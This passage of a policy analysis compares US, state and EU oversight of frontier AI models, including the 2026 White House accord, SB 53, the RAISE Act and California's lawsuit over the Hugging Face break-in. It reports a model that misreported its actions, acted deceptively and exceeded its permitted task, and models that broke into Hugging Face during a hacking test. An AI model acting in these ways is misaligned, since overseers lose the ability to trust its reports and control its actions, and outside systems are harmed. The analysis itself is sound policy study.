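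Officials can also change a voluntary test as soon as they learn that it measures the wrong thing, without formal rule-making. King proposes licensing evaluators and leaving the methods to them, which would keep some of this flexibility in a mandatory system. However, two evaluators might judge similar models differently, and developers would look for the more lenient evaluator.

Reviewers' mistakes do less damage when the review is advisory. If testers misread a result, the developer can explain the error and is formally free to release the model anyway. An agency that must approve each model has a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster but seldom notices the benefits lost when a product is delayed. Testers may also learn more from engineers who want help with a weakness than from a license application written by lawyers.

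Loesel's alternative to compulsory vetting keeps these advantages. Developers would give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, and officials would use the time to find threats and coordinate a response. This needs no new law, but it depends on developers remaining willing to take part and on CAISI's small budget.

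## Comparison with voluntary commitments and disclosure laws

Developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and California has had a disclosure law for frontier models since January 2026. Neither lets officials block a release. Both apply to some dangers and developers that the review under Executive Order 14409 does not cover, but they don't give defenders early access to models.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

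In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, to share information about risks, and to tell the public what their models could and couldn't do. The other promises concerned reports of flaws from outsiders, labels for AI-generated content, research on social risks, and using AI on problems such as disease.

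Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise, but it doesn't prove that the company's security was poor, since a sensible company keeps some of its defences secret.

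At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise closer to a release rule, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

Twelve companies published a framework, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded each one against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although specifying them was the main point of the Seoul promise. The study graded documents, so a company may behave better or worse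 than its score suggests.

### The accord of September 2026

Six developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company training and deploying frontier models is to have four layers of control:

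1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

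The accord is broader than the June order, whose test covers only hacking and whose review comes shortly before release. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the four points don't require the company to share the findings with the government or the public, or to delay a release until the findings are in.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Zuckerberg described it as a start. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move towards self-policing, the opposite direction from the White House's June order.

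CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. The companies also seem to be setting those standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its standards even if they are very low.

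A broken promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and many states have similar laws. Duball observed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but Trump soon made the FTC's chairman one of the leaders of a new AI task force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A specific promise with a date is easier to enforce under these laws than a general one about safety, so the December deadlines may matter more to a state attorney general than to the White House.

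### When a developer applies its own rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its release rules. A model that reaches the framework's Critical level of hacking ability needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August because the model might reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. (Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April for similar reasons.)

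OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes how the company reached its decision. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Since the model might have seen that benchmark's flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged Astra against a standard it had written itself and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Another judge might have disagreed, because the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI had other filters in place.

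On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more persistent than its predecessor, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)). The model behaved deceptively more often, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back.

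This is good evidence that a developer's own rules can stop the release of a finished or nearly finished product. The rules also caught an alignment problem, which the order's hacking benchmark does not measure. However, OpenAI announced the decision the day before its president met Trump at the White House, and while California was investigating the company. OpenAI also gave up less than usual by holding the model back, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and the company could go on selling it. The same decision would be much harder for a company whose best product was a year old and about to be overtaken by a rival's.

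Companies can also change their voluntary commitments. Since April 2025, the Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable from the company's side, but it means OpenAI may relax its requirements during a race, when they are most needed. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

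### California and New York

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or in enough detail. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Large" developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, have heavier duties.

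Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

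The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to block a release.

SB 53's most important provision may be its penalty for large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in breach of its published rules, and those rules were part of its SB 53 framework, California could have sued. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

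The fine is also small. In the earlier invented example, a large developer lost $5 million for each day of delay, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than the developer would lose in five hours. A developer that obeys the law probably does so because of its reputation, its investors, or the other lawsuits that a violation would bring.

New York's RAISE Act came close to being much stricter. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. Amendments in March 2026 removed both, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final act is mostly a copy of SB 53, with some differences:

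- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not 15 days.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.
- A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement about its ownership and paid a fee.

The last of these resembles a licence but concerns the company rather than the safety of its models. None of these duties applied in early December 2026, because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

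### The European Union and the draft federal act

Under the EU AI Act, officials hear about a model earlier. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will, which can be months before release. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report around the time of release and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity.

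These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. The EU therefore has a legal power to stop a model, though a developer doesn't need approval before release.

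US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order. It would put most of California's duties into federal law, with incident reports going to CAISI. It would also require large developers to hire licensed private auditors, an idea the sponsors carried over into the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would be due within a year of enactment and others every six months after that. Since the duty would lapse after three years, each developer would have about five audits.

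| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | Draft federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public, by release day | Public, by release day | Early notice to the Commission; safety report under the code | Public, by release day |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
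| Who gets incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities | CAISI |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation, per day |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None for CAISI; attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction |
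| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force | From 1 January 2027 | In force | Discussion draft |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first large state case against a developer over frontier-model testing relies on much older laws. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and soon afterwards he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

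SB 53 does not clearly cover the break-in. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test, but nobody had designed it to make them escape, so lawyers could argue over whether the incident counts. Bonta might have an easier case if he could show that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, since the framework must address risks from internal use.

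The draft federal act would probably have covered the incident, because its definition does not require actual harm. But the definition leaves out deception, so the act would not cover a model that hid its behaviour from its developer but did not escape.

Bonta has asked for more than he could get under SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. No court has yet ruled on any of this. If he wins on the deception claim, breaking voluntary commitments will become riskier, though companies may respond by promising less. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could also delay releases, which no regulator can do under SB 53.

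### A dangerous discovery two weeks before launch

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a closed model on 15 October and discovers on 1 October that the model can break into well-defended networks without help. Suppose also that nobody has used it for an attack and that the accord's controls are working. The table leaves out the draft federal act.

| Regime | What the developer must do | Who learns of it | Who can delay the launch |
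|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and the developer's own rules | Apply its framework | Its internal team, auditor and board | The developer |
| SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Follow its framework; publish a summary of its risk assessment by launch day | Everyone, possibly not until 15 October | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risk before selling in Europe | The AI Office, if the developer signed the code | The developer; the Commission can intervene |
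| Trusted-partner review | Nothing, on paper | Federal agencies, then partners | The developer on paper; officials in practice |

The discovery would not count as an incident under SB 53, because the capability has not harmed anyone. The state might first read about the model in the public report on launch day. If the developer had sent its quarterly summary of internal risks on 30 September, the next one would be due on 30 December, 11 weeks after the launch.

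A public report on launch day is useful to researchers and customers, but it gives defenders no head start because attackers can read it at the same time. The developer may also redact details for reasons of public safety or national security, as long as it explains in general terms what it removed and why. It would presumably remove the method of attack, which defenders would most want to know.

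Of the four regimes, only the review gets the model itself to defenders first. But the discovery has come too late for the planned launch on 15 October. If the developer gives the agencies access on 1 October and they take all 30 days, partners get the model on 31 October, 16 days after the planned launch. A two-week partner stage would then push the public launch to mid-November. The developer could still launch on 15 October if it was willing to risk the government's reaction.

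In the closest real case, GPT-6 Astra, the regimes worked alongside each other. OpenAI applied its framework, officials reviewed the model, and partners got it before paying customers. OpenAI also promised to publish a system card at launch. A system card can satisfy SB 53's reporting duty if it contains the required information. However, OpenAI had several weeks because it noticed the danger early. A developer with only two weeks would have to choose between keeping its launch date and giving partners time to make repairs.

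### How the regimes fit together

Disclosure laws cover much of what the review leaves out. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons and loss of control. The quarterly summaries it requires cover models that stay inside the company, as would the monthly reports proposed by the America First Policy Institute. Developers can tell in advance whether the law applies to them, and those it covers must comply.

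But these laws rely on the developer's own assessments. California's emergency office doesn't test models, and a developer may write an accurate summary and still miss a danger that NSA specialists would have found. CAISI's testing agreements fill some of this gap for the five developers that have them. A better arrangement would let state and federal officials compare what they have learned. SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the federal government, but the federal scheme has no published route for sending information to California.

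Giving trusted partners early access to a model may also trigger SB 53's reporting requirement, which developers may not have expected. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to government testers is evaluation, so it should not trigger a report. Trusted partners, however, use the model to find flaws in their own software. On a plain reading, that is deployment, and the developer must publish its report by the time the partners get access, even if the general release is two months away. The public would then know about the model during the partner stage, and outsiders could ask who the partners were. No court has ruled on this reading, and a developer could argue that its partners were mainly evaluating the model.

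Commitments are more likely to compete with legislation. The companies that made the 2023 promises meant to keep them until regulation covering much the same subjects came into force, and SB 53 later built on the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. The 2026 accord likewise states that it "may make sense" to turn its four steps into law. But Trump opposes new federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the House's earlier proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology. For now, the accord is being used as a substitute for a federal law. Trump's task force could change this, since its charter reportedly includes the question of whether developers should be legally required to report breaches to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027.

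The greater threat to state disclosure laws comes from Congress. For three years, the draft federal act would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these could include California's and New York's. In exchange, developers everywhere would have similar duties, along with regular outside audits, which neither state requires. That might be a reasonable trade, although Democrats on the House's AI commission opposed the draft within hours. A law that overrode the states without adding federal duties would be much worse, because the public would depend on the accord and on a review whose results are secret.
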